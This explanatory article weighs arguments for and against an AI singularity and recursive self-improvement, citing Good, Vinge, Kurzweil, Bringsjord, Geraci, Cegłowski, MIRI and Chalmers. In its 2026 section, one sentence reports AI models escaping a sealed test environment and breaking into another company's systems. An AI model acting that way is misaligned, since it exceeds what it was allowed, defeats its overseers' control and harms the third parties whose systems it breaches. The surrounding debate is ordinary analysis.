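# Is belief in an AI singularity magical thinking? The arguments over self-improving machines and godlike capability

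## What the singularity claim says

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes the human level and improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or steer events. The argument is that if machines become good enough at designing machines, each generation can build a better one, perhaps faster than the last. Several heads of leading AI companies say that this process has started. Critics call the belief a faith, or magical thinking. A third group accepts that AI can help to build better AI but doubts that this leads to runaway improvement. People on all sides use the word "singularity" for several different claims, so they are often not arguing about the same one.

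### From Good to Kurzweil

The core argument comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought people would never need to invent anything again, so long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

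By definition, the first ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than the people who built it, so it can build a better one unless it is already the best possible. That step follows almost from logic alone. But an explosion also depends on how much better the second machine is, how long it takes to build, and whether the next improvement is as large as the last, and the argument establishes none of these. On a related point, Good guessed, without giving a derivation, that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He defended speculating on the grounds that a field needs speculation most in its early stages.

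Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "singularity" the name for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The word was already in use. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes a recollection of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, remarking in the 1950s that accelerating technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", though he apparently had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge thought greater-than-human intelligence could come from a computer, a network that "wakes up" together with its users, a very close link between person and machine, or improved human biology. He expected it between 2005 and 2030.

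Vinge argued partly by analogy. Animals adapt to new problems hardly faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can run "what if" scenarios in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such scenarios faster still would be ahead of us by a comparable margin, and it could create an even greater mind sooner than we could. Vinge called the event a singularity because the models people use to understand the world would stop working there, and "a new reality rules". Good had written about machines overtaking people, and Vinge added that people living before the event cannot forecast what follows it.

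In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued from the history of technology that technological progress speeds itself up. Engineers use the tools of one generation to make the next, success attracts more resources, and when one method reaches its limits another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found growth steeper than exponential. Speed per thousand dollars doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by 2001. For technology as a whole, he estimated that the pace of change doubles about every decade. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the pace of 2000 add up to roughly 20,000 years of progress in one century, the figure Kurzweil gives. The arithmetic is correct, but it is unclear whether anyone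 can measure "years of progress".

Kurzweil's singularity is the nearly vertical stretch of that curve, where change becomes so fast that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He says the growth rates stay finite, so he is not predicting a mathematical singularity, in which growth reaches infinity at a finite date, as an exponential curve never does. He differs from Vinge on what happens to people. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts that they will merge with their technology and gain control over their own mortality, and he thinks it possible to say meaningful things about life afterwards.

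These versions can fail separately. If computer chips stopped improving, Kurzweil's curve would no longer hold, but Good's argument still might, because a better designer may get more out of the same hardware. Good's argument would fail if machines turned out to be bad at designing machines, but Kurzweil could still point to a century of acceleration driven by people.

### Four claims in one

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three terms. Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, the intelligence explosion is the process it drives, and the singularity is the supposed end state. In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which in turn helps build still better AI, with or without human involvement. Some writers reserve the term for a system that designs its own successor with no human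 help, which is a much stricter requirement.

Anyone who wants to judge the whole claim needs a finer division:

1. AI does the work of AI research.
2. The loop sustains itself or speeds up.
3. The result far exceeds human intelligence.
4. That intelligence brings near-unlimited power over the world.

Each of these can be false even if everything above it on the list is true. A laboratory might automate its research completely and still slow down, if each improvement took more work to find than the last (economists call this diminishing returns) and the gains in AI ability did not compensate for the extra work. Zhang and colleagues make a related distinction between a system that gets better at its tasks within a fixed method and one that gets better at improving. They find no deployed system that has convincingly done the latter.

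"Far exceeds human intelligence" can also mean two things. Vinge distinguished a mind like ours that runs much faster from a mind of a better kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. A self-improvement loop might produce a faster mind without ever producing a better kind. Speed alone would still matter a great deal, because a thousand competent researchers who never sleep could accomplish a lot even if none of them were a genius.

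A pharmacologist can be certain that AI will soon do all of AI research and still deny that the result will be godlike, meaning able to do almost anything physics allows, and quickly. To find out what a pill does to people over twenty years, somebody has to take it for twenty years. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that full recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. But it also concedes that more intelligence is not enough to learn a drug's effects over decades of use without waiting, or to hold an election before the constitution allows one. A believer in godlike capability has to answer that simulation could replace the waiting. This claim about biology and computation may be true, but the pharmacologist can reject it without contradicting herself.

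### What "magical thinking" can mean

The accusation of magical thinking, like the singularity claim itself, combines several ideas. A critic may mean that people believe in the singularity without evidence, that nobody has explained how it would happen, or that hope or dread drives the belief. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, from around 2014, makes all three charges within a few pages. It calls the singularity a belief system that lacks evidence, accuses its adherents of "hand-waving" over an unspecified technological leap, and labels it "the rapture for nerds".

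Philosophers call belief held on faith, without support from proof or observation, fideism. Measurements can answer a charge of fideism, but only for the claim they measure. A chart of how much code AI writes is evidence about whether AI does AI research, but not about whether a superintelligence could cure ageing in a week. It also counts in a believer's favour to have said in advance what would prove the belief wrong, as Vinge did, at least roughly. He wrote that if the singularity was not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

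Another complaint is that accounts of the singularity don't explain the mechanism, and the best examples come from fiction. Popular Science points out that science-fiction writers tend to skip the moment when the machine becomes conscious. In Vinge's own novella *True Names*, a forgotten piece of a government security program grows into a mind over some years, and the story covers this in a few paragraphs near the end. Kurzweil rather invites the complaint when he compares algorithms to Harry Potter's incantations. He meant that a small slip ruins either one, but an engineer can take an algorithm apart and test the pieces, which isn't possible with a spell.

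Arguments for the singularity also differ in how much evidence they offer and how well they explain the mechanism. Good proposed a mechanism but had no data, while Kurzweil had a great deal of data but a looser account of why the curves should continue. A critic therefore has to answer the two arguments separately.

Writers on the singularity express both hope and fear. Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He granted that the machine's value might be negative, but still suggested putting it at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, because the machine would give humanity a good chance of lasting indefinitely. Vinge imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and, a few lines later, human extinction. Kurzweil promises that people will live as long as they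 want. These hopes and fears have no bearing on whether the belief is true. Cancer researchers badly want a cure, and nobody treats that as a reason to think there isn't one. But strong feelings do give outsiders a reason to check the evidence more carefully.

### How a model is made

Whether there is a mechanism depends on what an AI system would be improving. Today's leading systems are developed from large language models, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At the start of training, the weights produce nonsense. A computer feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction more accurate. It repeats this over more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes.

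A later stage of training teaches the model to solve problems. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the method behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and when an attempt succeeds, training makes that kind of text more likely in future. The method works best where success is easy to check, as with code, which either passes its tests or fails them. It is harder to see how a computer could check whether a model has chosen a good research question.

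How good a finished model is depends on its training compute, algorithms and data. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model. The algorithms are the shape of the function, the rule for adjusting the weights, and many techniques for keeping a large run stable. When better algorithms yield more capability from the same training compute, researchers call this algorithmic progress. Data is the text, code and practice problems that the model trains on. Researchers improve algorithms and data mostly by experiment. They change one thing in a small trial run, compare the result with the old version, and try the changes that worked at larger scale. Some progress comes from famous breakthroughs, but Anthropic says most comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

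An AI system could help with nearly all of this. It can write practice problems, rewrite training code to run faster, or run a hundred small experiments overnight. Anthropic regularly tests new Claude models by having them speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Compute is harder to increase. Software can use chips more efficiently and help design them, but somebody still has to build the factories and the power lines.

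A model's weights stay fixed after training ends. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), stress that a model in use does not learn from what it does, and that a smarter one requires another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of specialist chips and enormous amounts of energy. "Self-improvement" is therefore a loose term for the improvement of a whole enterprise of people, models, code and machines, in which each model at most helps to make its successor.

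### The dispute in 2026

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Zahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* that he also said he had been waiting for this his whole life and expected it to be "awesome for the world". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contrasts Altman's gentle singularity with Kurzweil's unmistakable break. In Altman's version, the change begins while people remain in control and daily life still looks normal, so almost any new capability could count as a sign of it.

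Riemer and Peter answer that current systems meet neither half of Vinge's definition. A model does not change its own weights as it runs, and people start every training run. They also reject the idea that human and machine intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Fixed weights do rule out a program that rewrites itself as it runs. They are less of a problem for Good's argument, in which one machine designs another, and a laboratory that uses one model to help build the next is doing something close to that.

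It is an open question how close AI is to full recursive self-improvement. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase in May 2026, and Google (2026) put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April, all of it approved by engineers. But Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted in August that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Anthropic itself said of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet".

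## The case that belief in the singularity rests on faith

A belief can turn out to be true and still have been a matter of faith. A gambler who is certain that the next card is an ace has no good reason for his certainty, even if an ace comes up. The most careful critics of the singularity make a similar argument. They allow that machines may one day far surpass human intelligence, but say that the people who believe this will happen don't have good enough reasons for their belief.

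*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello, 2012) turns the complaint into a formal argument. Selmer Bringsjord, the lead author, works on AI and had conceded twenty years earlier that a computer would some day pass for a person in written conversation. The paper defines the singularity as the arrival, within a century, of machines vastly more intelligent than people. Bringsjord and his co-authors consider a century generous, because most of the forecasters they cite named dates no later than 2030.

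### An argument from the philosophy of miracles

The argument starts from the miracles of Christianity, such as the Resurrection. Such an event is weighty, meaning that rational people who learned of it would change their beliefs and conduct a good deal. It is unseen, because it involves beings or events that nobody now alive has observed. It is also remote in time, lying beyond the recent past or the immediate future. The singularity has all three features. Bringsjord and colleagues say that philosophers can therefore examine belief in the singularity as they would belief in a miracle, because the two claims have the same structure. They do not call the singularity supernatural.

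They grade beliefs on a nine-step scale borrowed from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which runs from "certainly false" to "certain". A proposition in the middle is "counterbalanced", meaning that a rational person would not bet on it either way. The steps above that are "probable", "beyond reasonable doubt", "evident" and "certain". For example, it is certain that 1 = 1. If you see a cup on the desk in front of you, it is evident that the cup is there, but not certain, because you might be hallucinating.

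Two kinds of support can justify belief in a weighty, unseen and remote event: a valid deductive argument whose premises are all at least probable, or direct perception of the event, perhaps extended by deduction. Anyone who believes without either is a fideist, meaning that each of their arguments for the belief contains at least one proposition that is counterbalanced or worse. One such premise is enough, because an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise.

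They apply this test to Good's argument, in a version that the philosopher David Chalmers published in 2010:

1. There will be AI as intelligent as people.
2. If there is AI as intelligent as people, it will create AI more intelligent than people.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than people, it will create superintelligence.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence will come. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how well supported the premises are, and Bringsjord and colleagues test the first premise against each grade in turn.

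The first premise isn't certain. Mathematicians have described imaginary machines that can compute things no ordinary computer could, and human minds might conceivably be machines of that kind. If they are, an ordinary computer could never match them. Nothing in logic or mathematics contradicts this supposition, so nobody can prove the premise. The premise isn't beyond reasonable doubt either, because some philosophers, including Bringsjord, have defended the supposition at book length, and it is reasonable to doubt that they are wrong. Nor was the premise evident in 2012, when what people could see pointed the other way. A sharp toddler made "a mockery" of any computer trying to hold a conversation, and no machine could take a mathematical description of a function and write a program to compute it, even for the easy functions in an introductory programming class.

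Their first argument against "probable" is that people have been working on the mechanics of reasoning since Aristotle, and after two thousand years no machine could program as well as a mediocre beginner. They concede that this "isn't much of an argument". Their second, more interesting argument is that if believers know that machines smarter than people will probably arrive, they must know what being smarter means. They searched the literature for an account of the difference and found none. They say that greater speed isn't enough. We already know a method for playing perfect chess, which is to work through every possible game, and if aliens arrived with hardware fast enough to use it, nobody should be very impressed. A believer would have to describe the difference in terms of the functions that the smarter machine can compute and people cannot.

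So they conclude that belief in the singularity is fideism, and they say this is true whatever happens later. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, the people who believed in it in 2012 will have been right without good reason, like the gambler with his ace.

### How strong the argument is

The weakest-link rule is more lenient than it looks, because a belief can meet Bringsjord's standard for rationality and still be unlikely by the believer's own estimates. Suppose the first premise has a 70% chance of being true, the second has a 70% chance if the first is true, and the third has a 70% chance if the first two are. Every link is probable, so the belief passes the test, but the chance that all three premises are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

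The same arithmetic shows that the charge of faith applies only to people who believe outright that the singularity will happen. Someone who gives it a 34% chance thinks only that it might, and may reasonably want governments to prepare for it, much as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. Plenty of people who worry about superintelligence have never claimed more than a serious chance of it. The paper mentions in a footnote that the stakes could give someone a reason to believe beyond the evidence, as in Pascal's wager on God, but does not pursue the idea.

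The requirement of direct perception isn't much use either, because nobody can perceive an event that hasn't happened yet. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse would fail the same test. Her prediction is justified by a deductive argument from premises that observation has made probable. A believer in the singularity needs the same kind of argument, so whether the premises are probable is an ordinary question about evidence, and the answer can change from year to year.

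In a comment printed with the chapter, Vinge replied that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics. He argued that science works best when clever experiments rule out as many wrong ideas as possible, but people can rarely run such experiments on future technology. Planners instead draw up several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true. Some of the people involved will act on faith, and Vinge didn't mind. Entrepreneurs without any faith would fail less often, he wrote, but the world would lose or postpone many good inventions. His reply is a sensible defence of preparing for the singularity, but it concedes most of Bringsjord's case against believing in it.

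Vinge had a better answer to the complaint that nobody can say what greater intelligence consists in. He described a program that could converse as well as a person on any subject for any length of time, and then supposed that it ran much faster. He called this "weak superhumanity", "weak" because he also expected minds that were better in kind and not just faster. He agreed that the software of 2012 would remain absurd at any speed. But a human-level mind sped up a thousandfold is at least as definite a goal as passing Turing's test, and it would plainly be more capable than a person.

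Demanding a list of functions that only the smarter machine can compute also seems odd, because every general-purpose computer can compute the same functions given enough time and memory. By this measure, a home computer from 1985 equals the largest data centre, and an average student would presumably equal Einstein if each had unlimited paper and patience. Most of what people mean by intelligence is how much someone can work out in a limited time.

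Michael Anissimov, a futurist writer, disputed the idea that human minds can do more than any computer. He argued that cognitive scientists broadly agree that thinking is a collection of procedures a standard computer could carry out. He attributed the opposing view to human exceptionalism, the intuition that people have something no machine could copy, and said that similar intuitions about immaterial souls and our separateness from animals had already been discredited. This is a fair reply to the claim that the first premise is open to reasonable doubt, but it doesn't support the second and third premises. Anissimov also said that exceptionalists start from the intuition and look for arguments afterwards, which explains a belief by its motive, as critics do with believers in the singularity.

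### What depended on the evidence of 2012

The comparisons with a toddler and a programming class no longer support the argument, because AI systems in 2026 hold long conversations on nearly any subject and write a large part of the code at the companies that build them. In *The Slowdown Hypothesis*, in the same volume, Plebe and Perconti (2012) wrote that "not one" artificial system could design new algorithms, the ability that matters most for Good's argument, but AI systems have since done so.

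In a 2011 abstract of the fideism paper, Bringsjord and Bringsjord said that directly perceived facts, including the toddler's superiority, count against the singularity. If a machine's failure to talk was evidence against the first premise, its success must, by the same reasoning, be evidence for it. Vinge thought at the time that the programming problem sounded doable with the computers of 2012, and he asked to hear more.

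Other parts of the case are as strong as they were in 2012. Nobody can prove the first premise, and a philosopher can still hold that minds exceed computers. More importantly, the paper barely examines the second and third premises. It says in passing that there seems to be no reason to think human-level AI could produce something better, then returns to what "smarter" means. The intelligence explosion depends on those two premises, and a chatbot's fluency does not make either of them probable. The verdict on the believers of 2012 therefore can't simply be applied to those of 2026, who have much better evidence for the first premise and whose case for the other two must be judged separately.

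### The resemblance to religion

Other critics focus on the structure of the belief. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compares popular science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. In the apocalypses, evil makes good people suffer, but God will soon defeat it and found a new kingdom, where the saved will live for ever in glorified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the problem is the human body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. They expect technology to solve this soon by moving minds into machines, where they will live for ever in a virtual world. They even expect sufficiently powerful computers to bring back the dead by simulating them.

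*The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012) quotes Geraci's list of what the two ideas share: a world divided in two, a feeling of alienation, a radically new world that ends it, and purified bodies for those who live there. Geraci's comparison with Japan makes it less likely that the resemblance is a coincidence. Shinto finds sacred power in rocks, trees and even manufactured things, and Japanese factories once brought in priests to perform rites for new industrial robots. People there gave robots a place in religious life without needing to escape from their own bodies into robots. Japanese and Western engineers had similar machines, so the machines alone can't explain why Western authors told a story about salvation.

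Cole-Turner compares Kurzweil to Hal Lindsey, the evangelical author who argued in 1970 that Christ would carry believers up into the sky within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. Both men describe distinct stages in the transformation of the cosmos and expected it within a generation. But Lindsey worked out his date from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, while Kurzweil worked from the speed and price of computers, which anyone can measure again.

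The parallel also fits some claims far better than others. It is nearly exact for uploaded minds and simulated ancestors, but Good's argument needs neither, and a laboratory that uses one model to write training code for the next does not resemble anything in Revelation. Geraci says that these promises shape public debate about robots whether or not they are plausible, and he leaves others to judge whether they are.

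Rejecting a belief because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its tail, and chemists accept the ring because experiments support it. Francis Heylighen, a cybernetician who commented on another chapter of the 2012 volume, kept the origin of an idea separate from its plausibility. He found it obvious that the dream of living on as software comes straight from religion, but he also thought a person could in principle survive by replacing body parts with electronics one at a time.

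### When to judge from outside

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made the argument from resemblance most sharply in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words. He first sets out what he takes to be the premises of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name: thinking minds exist and arise from ordinary physics, no law caps intelligence at the human level, and computers can still get much faster. The remaining premises are that an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, so it could redesign itself without years of schooling, and that it would find self-improvement useful whatever its goals were.

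The premises up to faster computers assume very little, and most of Cegłowski's objections to the mechanism concern the last two. He argues that a brain surgeon can't find the part of her own brain that is good at surgery, operate on it, and repeat until she is the best surgeon who ever lived. An artificial mind's abilities may be just as hard to isolate. The AI of 2016 improved mainly because engineers fed it more data, and he saw nothing in it that a machine could keep tweaking. The six premises, like Good's argument, also leave open how much each redesign gains, though he doesn't raise this objection.

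But Cegłowski doesn't think listeners should rely on such objections, because clever speakers can argue people into anything. In his example, strangers in robes come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years, and after an hour their case seems airtight. A listener who takes the "inside view" judges the argument itself and finds it convincing. Taking the "outside view" means noticing the robes, the remote compound and the way they all speak in unison, and concluding that they are a cult. Cegłowski sees an all-powerful being, an urgent deadline and a need for money in the belief in superintelligence, and he calls it a religion that lets atheists build their god instead of believing in one at the outset.

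The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since long before the current boom, answered him point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The response accepts that an idea's cranky appearance is some evidence against it, but argues that the appearance should matter much less once you have heard the arguments. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who dismissed the Wright brothers for that reason was mistaken. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, so you have to look at their results to tell them apart. The response also argues that the outside view is too easy to use against people who are unusual and right. Norman Borlaug, whose wheat varieties prevented famines, would have sounded like a megalomaniac if he had predicted how many lives he would save.

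Whether MIRI or Cegłowski is right depends on the audience. MIRI's advice works for people who can tell a good argument from a bad one. Cegłowski was speaking to people who suspect they can't. If they would find the case convincing whether or not it was sound, then being convinced is weak evidence that it is, and they are right to be cautious. Their caution should still give way to results that don't depend on anyone's eloquence, as doubts about the Wright brothers did once spectators had watched them fly.

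MIRI also listed five propositions and said it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it stopped believing any of them, which the strangers in robes would not do. One proposition, specific enough for someone to check, is that computing ability can feed back into self-improvement so strongly that it doubles in closer to weeks than years.

### Prophets with an interest

In his 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, asks who gains from the belief. He observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. He argues that investors may forgive a company for having no clear path to profit if it is making humanity's last invention, and that regulators will defer to the company's experts if no one else understands the danger. He compares the older theoretical writing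 on superintelligence to medieval theology because it was intricate and cut off from real AI systems, though he grants that it clarified questions about control that later proved useful. He also complains that human-level AI has been predicted to be a couple of decades away since the middle of the last century, which is soon enough to justify investment now but too distant for anyone to be held to account.

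Part of the case is about priorities. O'Sullivan wants people to think about the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates, and he believes talk of superintelligence draws attention away from her. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) calls this the Distraction Argument and treats it as one of three common objections to worrying about extinction. The argument may well be a good reason to redirect attention and money, but the worker's situation has no bearing on whether a machine can design a better machine.

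Speakers' interests do bear on the evidence, because much of what the public hears about superintelligence is testimony. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI executive has a 90% chance of announcing that superintelligence is near if it is, and a 60% chance if it isn't, since the announcement attracts investors either way. A listener who began at even odds should now think there is a 60% chance that superintelligence is near. If the speaker had nothing to gain and only a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, the listener should move to 90%. If the executive would make the announcement regardless, the listener should stay at 50%. An interest can therefore make testimony worthless as evidence, but the testimony counts against the claim only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the claim is false.

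Former employees gain less than current ones from an AI company's reputation for world-changing power. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026) reports a former Anthropic researcher's warning that the systems the company was rushing to build "could kill us all by the end of the decade". But such warnings are weaker evidence than independent testimony. O'Sullivan notes that OpenAI recruited its staff with talk of saving humanity. If other laboratories attract the same kind of person, many of their researchers will have believed in superintelligence before they saw any evidence from the inside.

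Commercial interest also poorly explains where the idea began. Good published in 1965 and Vinge in 1993, when neither had an AI company to finance. Critics disagree about the idea's origin. O'Sullivan traces it to nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* cites Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who trace today's debates to 1990s science fiction. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry itself. All of them, along with Geraci, may be partly right, but judging whether the second premise is true doesn't require knowing how much each origin contributed.

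### Does anyone have to know how?

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, addresses the mechanism of recursive self-improvement in a video clip that Häggström (2026) quotes at length in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. She says the prediction that AI will outsmart people by 2030 depends on this mechanism, but nobody can name the operations a machine would have to carry out to build one smarter than us. If anyone could, she argues, they would have built it already. She concludes that the prediction is pure speculation and that there is "no rational basis for concern".

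Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, makes much the same charge against the AI companies. He argues that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible, and that the companies get round this by saying their models will work it out. He calls recursive self-improvement a rhetorical crutch. This complaint is closely related to Bringsjord's, but Hattiangadi and Newport ask how anyone would produce greater intelligence, while Bringsjord asked what it would consist in.

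Olle Häggström, a mathematician at the same Stockholm research institute as Hattiangadi, replies that her argument would apply to any future technology, because it relies only on the fact that superintelligence doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows exactly how to build a technology that doesn't exist yet, so by her reasoning nobody should worry about or plan for any future invention, and economists could not forecast growth, which comes largely from new technology. Häggström's best example is nuclear power. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Nobody had built one yet, so by Hattiangadi's reasoning their warning had no rational basis.

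The Szilard example answers the claim that there is "no rational basis for concern", but it also helps the skeptics a little. In 1933 Szilard had a mechanism but no material that would support it. By the time of the letter, physicists had split uranium and found by measurement that each split releases more than one new neutron, so a chain reaction could plausibly sustain itself. Cegłowski opens his talk by describing how the bomb's designers worked out beforehand that a test would not set fire to the atmosphere. He says they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for minds that improve minds. A defender of the singularity in 2026 has more than Szilard had in 1933, since AI already does part of the work of AI research, but it is much less clear whether anyone has the equivalent of the neutron count.

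Hattiangadi's argument has a further weakness, which Häggström does not mention. People have already built machines without being able to name the operations those machines perform. Nobody wrote down the steps by which a language model translates Finnish or finds a bug. Engineers set up a training process and a way of scoring the results, and training produced the steps. Evolution produced the human brain with no understanding at all. A laboratory could build a better AI researcher in the same way, as long as it could recognise a better one. Newport would reply that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He may be right, but that is a prediction about what training can achieve, and experiments can test it.

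Part of Hattiangadi's case still holds. She called it baseless to say that superhuman AI is likely by 2030, and predicting a year requires some idea of how fast AI will improve, as well as a possible mechanism. Hattiangadi (2025) had also argued, in a seminar called *Artificial General Intelligence*, that companies will probably build an "ersatz-AGI", which imitates intelligent behaviour but lacks capacities essential to human intelligence, above all moral action. If so, much talk about machine minds is confused, but Good's argument is unaffected, since it requires only an imitation of an AI researcher that makes real improvements to AI.

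### What the charge would have to show

A critic who says that belief in the singularity rests on faith has to specify which claim they mean. Measurements already support claims about AI's share of AI research, so believing those doesn't require faith. If the critic means the claim that the self-improvement loop will speed up and carry machines far past human ability, they need to argue that the second or third premise is no more likely to be true than false on current evidence. Religious parallels and OpenAI's finances can't show that. The maxim that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence would raise the standard, but the critic would still have to examine the evidence and show that it falls short.

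The critic also has to establish how confident the believer is. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a one-in-ten chance is making a much weaker claim than someone who is sure of it. To object to the weaker claim, the critic would have to argue that even one in ten is too high, or that nobody can responsibly give a number.

Last, a critic should be able to show that no result would change the believer's mind, because faith in the sense that matters here survives any result. This is difficult to show for MIRI because of its list of propositions. It would be easier for Altman's gentle singularity, because it is hard to think of anything that could happen next year to prove him wrong.

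## The case that recursive self-improvement is a serious possibility

Bringsjord focused mostly on the first premise of Good's argument, that machines will become as intelligent as people. The argument's defenders have worked harder on the next steps, in which those machines produce something far more intelligent. David Chalmers, whose three premises Bringsjord tested, gave reasons for each. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, have since quantified the computers, factories and research staff involved.

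### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He expects AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

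Each step includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, a shortage of energy or lack of interest. The argument would still be wrong if capable designers with enough money and electricity tried to build AI+ and could not.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first step. One is that the brain, like the heart, is an organ whose parts obey physical laws, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second argument is weaker because evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and he allows that it may also have needed enormous luck.

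Bringsjord suggests that human minds may compute things no ordinary computer can, but Chalmers replies that the argument does not require an ordinary computer. If the brain exploits some exotic physical process, as the physicist Roger Penrose believes, engineers could try to build a machine that exploits it too. The mind might be out of their reach only if it had a non-physical part that steered behaviour. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that it steers behaviour in a way no machine could copy. He also measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine could count as superintelligent without being conscious.

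The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether people build the first AI with a method that Chalmers calls "extendible", meaning one they can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Parents already produce human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that they can't have cleverer babies by getting better at conceiving them. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, since a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can change the learning algorithm or train for longer, and it is the method today's laboratories use. To reject this step, an opponent would have to hold that human intelligence is close to the highest possible, or that people's ability to build minds stops at exactly the human level. Either could be true, but it would be quite a coincidence.

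### The assumption that carries the argument

The last step is Good's loop. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than anyone alive. Since it is a better designer than they are, it builds a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, which then does the same. After 49 rounds, the newest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the most intelligent person, although it may not be meaningful to measure intelligence this way.

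This works only if a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and says it is the argument's most crucial assumption. If each gain were instead half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on), the machines would keep improving for ever but never get more than about 21% past the human level. Both cases begin with a machine that improves on its makers, so seeing that first improvement isn't enough to tell which case we are in.

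Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the obstacles built into intelligence itself. He replies that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. For example, Turing could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing of importance. This shows that ability matters a great deal to design, but not that the second improvement is as easy to find as the first. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) calls the growth assumptions behind such arguments scientifically implausible.

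Proportionality only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, over enough rounds to reach superintelligence. The argument also doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, which Riemer and Peter deny exists. Chalmers restates it with a narrower ability, such as programming. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and each such program can write one that is proportionately better at programming, then programming ability explodes. Other abilities increase too if they correlate with it.

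This version is easier to defend, but it implies less. People care about an explosion because of how it would affect science, war, peace or happiness, and each of those effects needs a separate argument linking it to programming ability. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness. A machine could be a superb programmer and still have poor judgement about which wars to avoid.

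### Copies and speed

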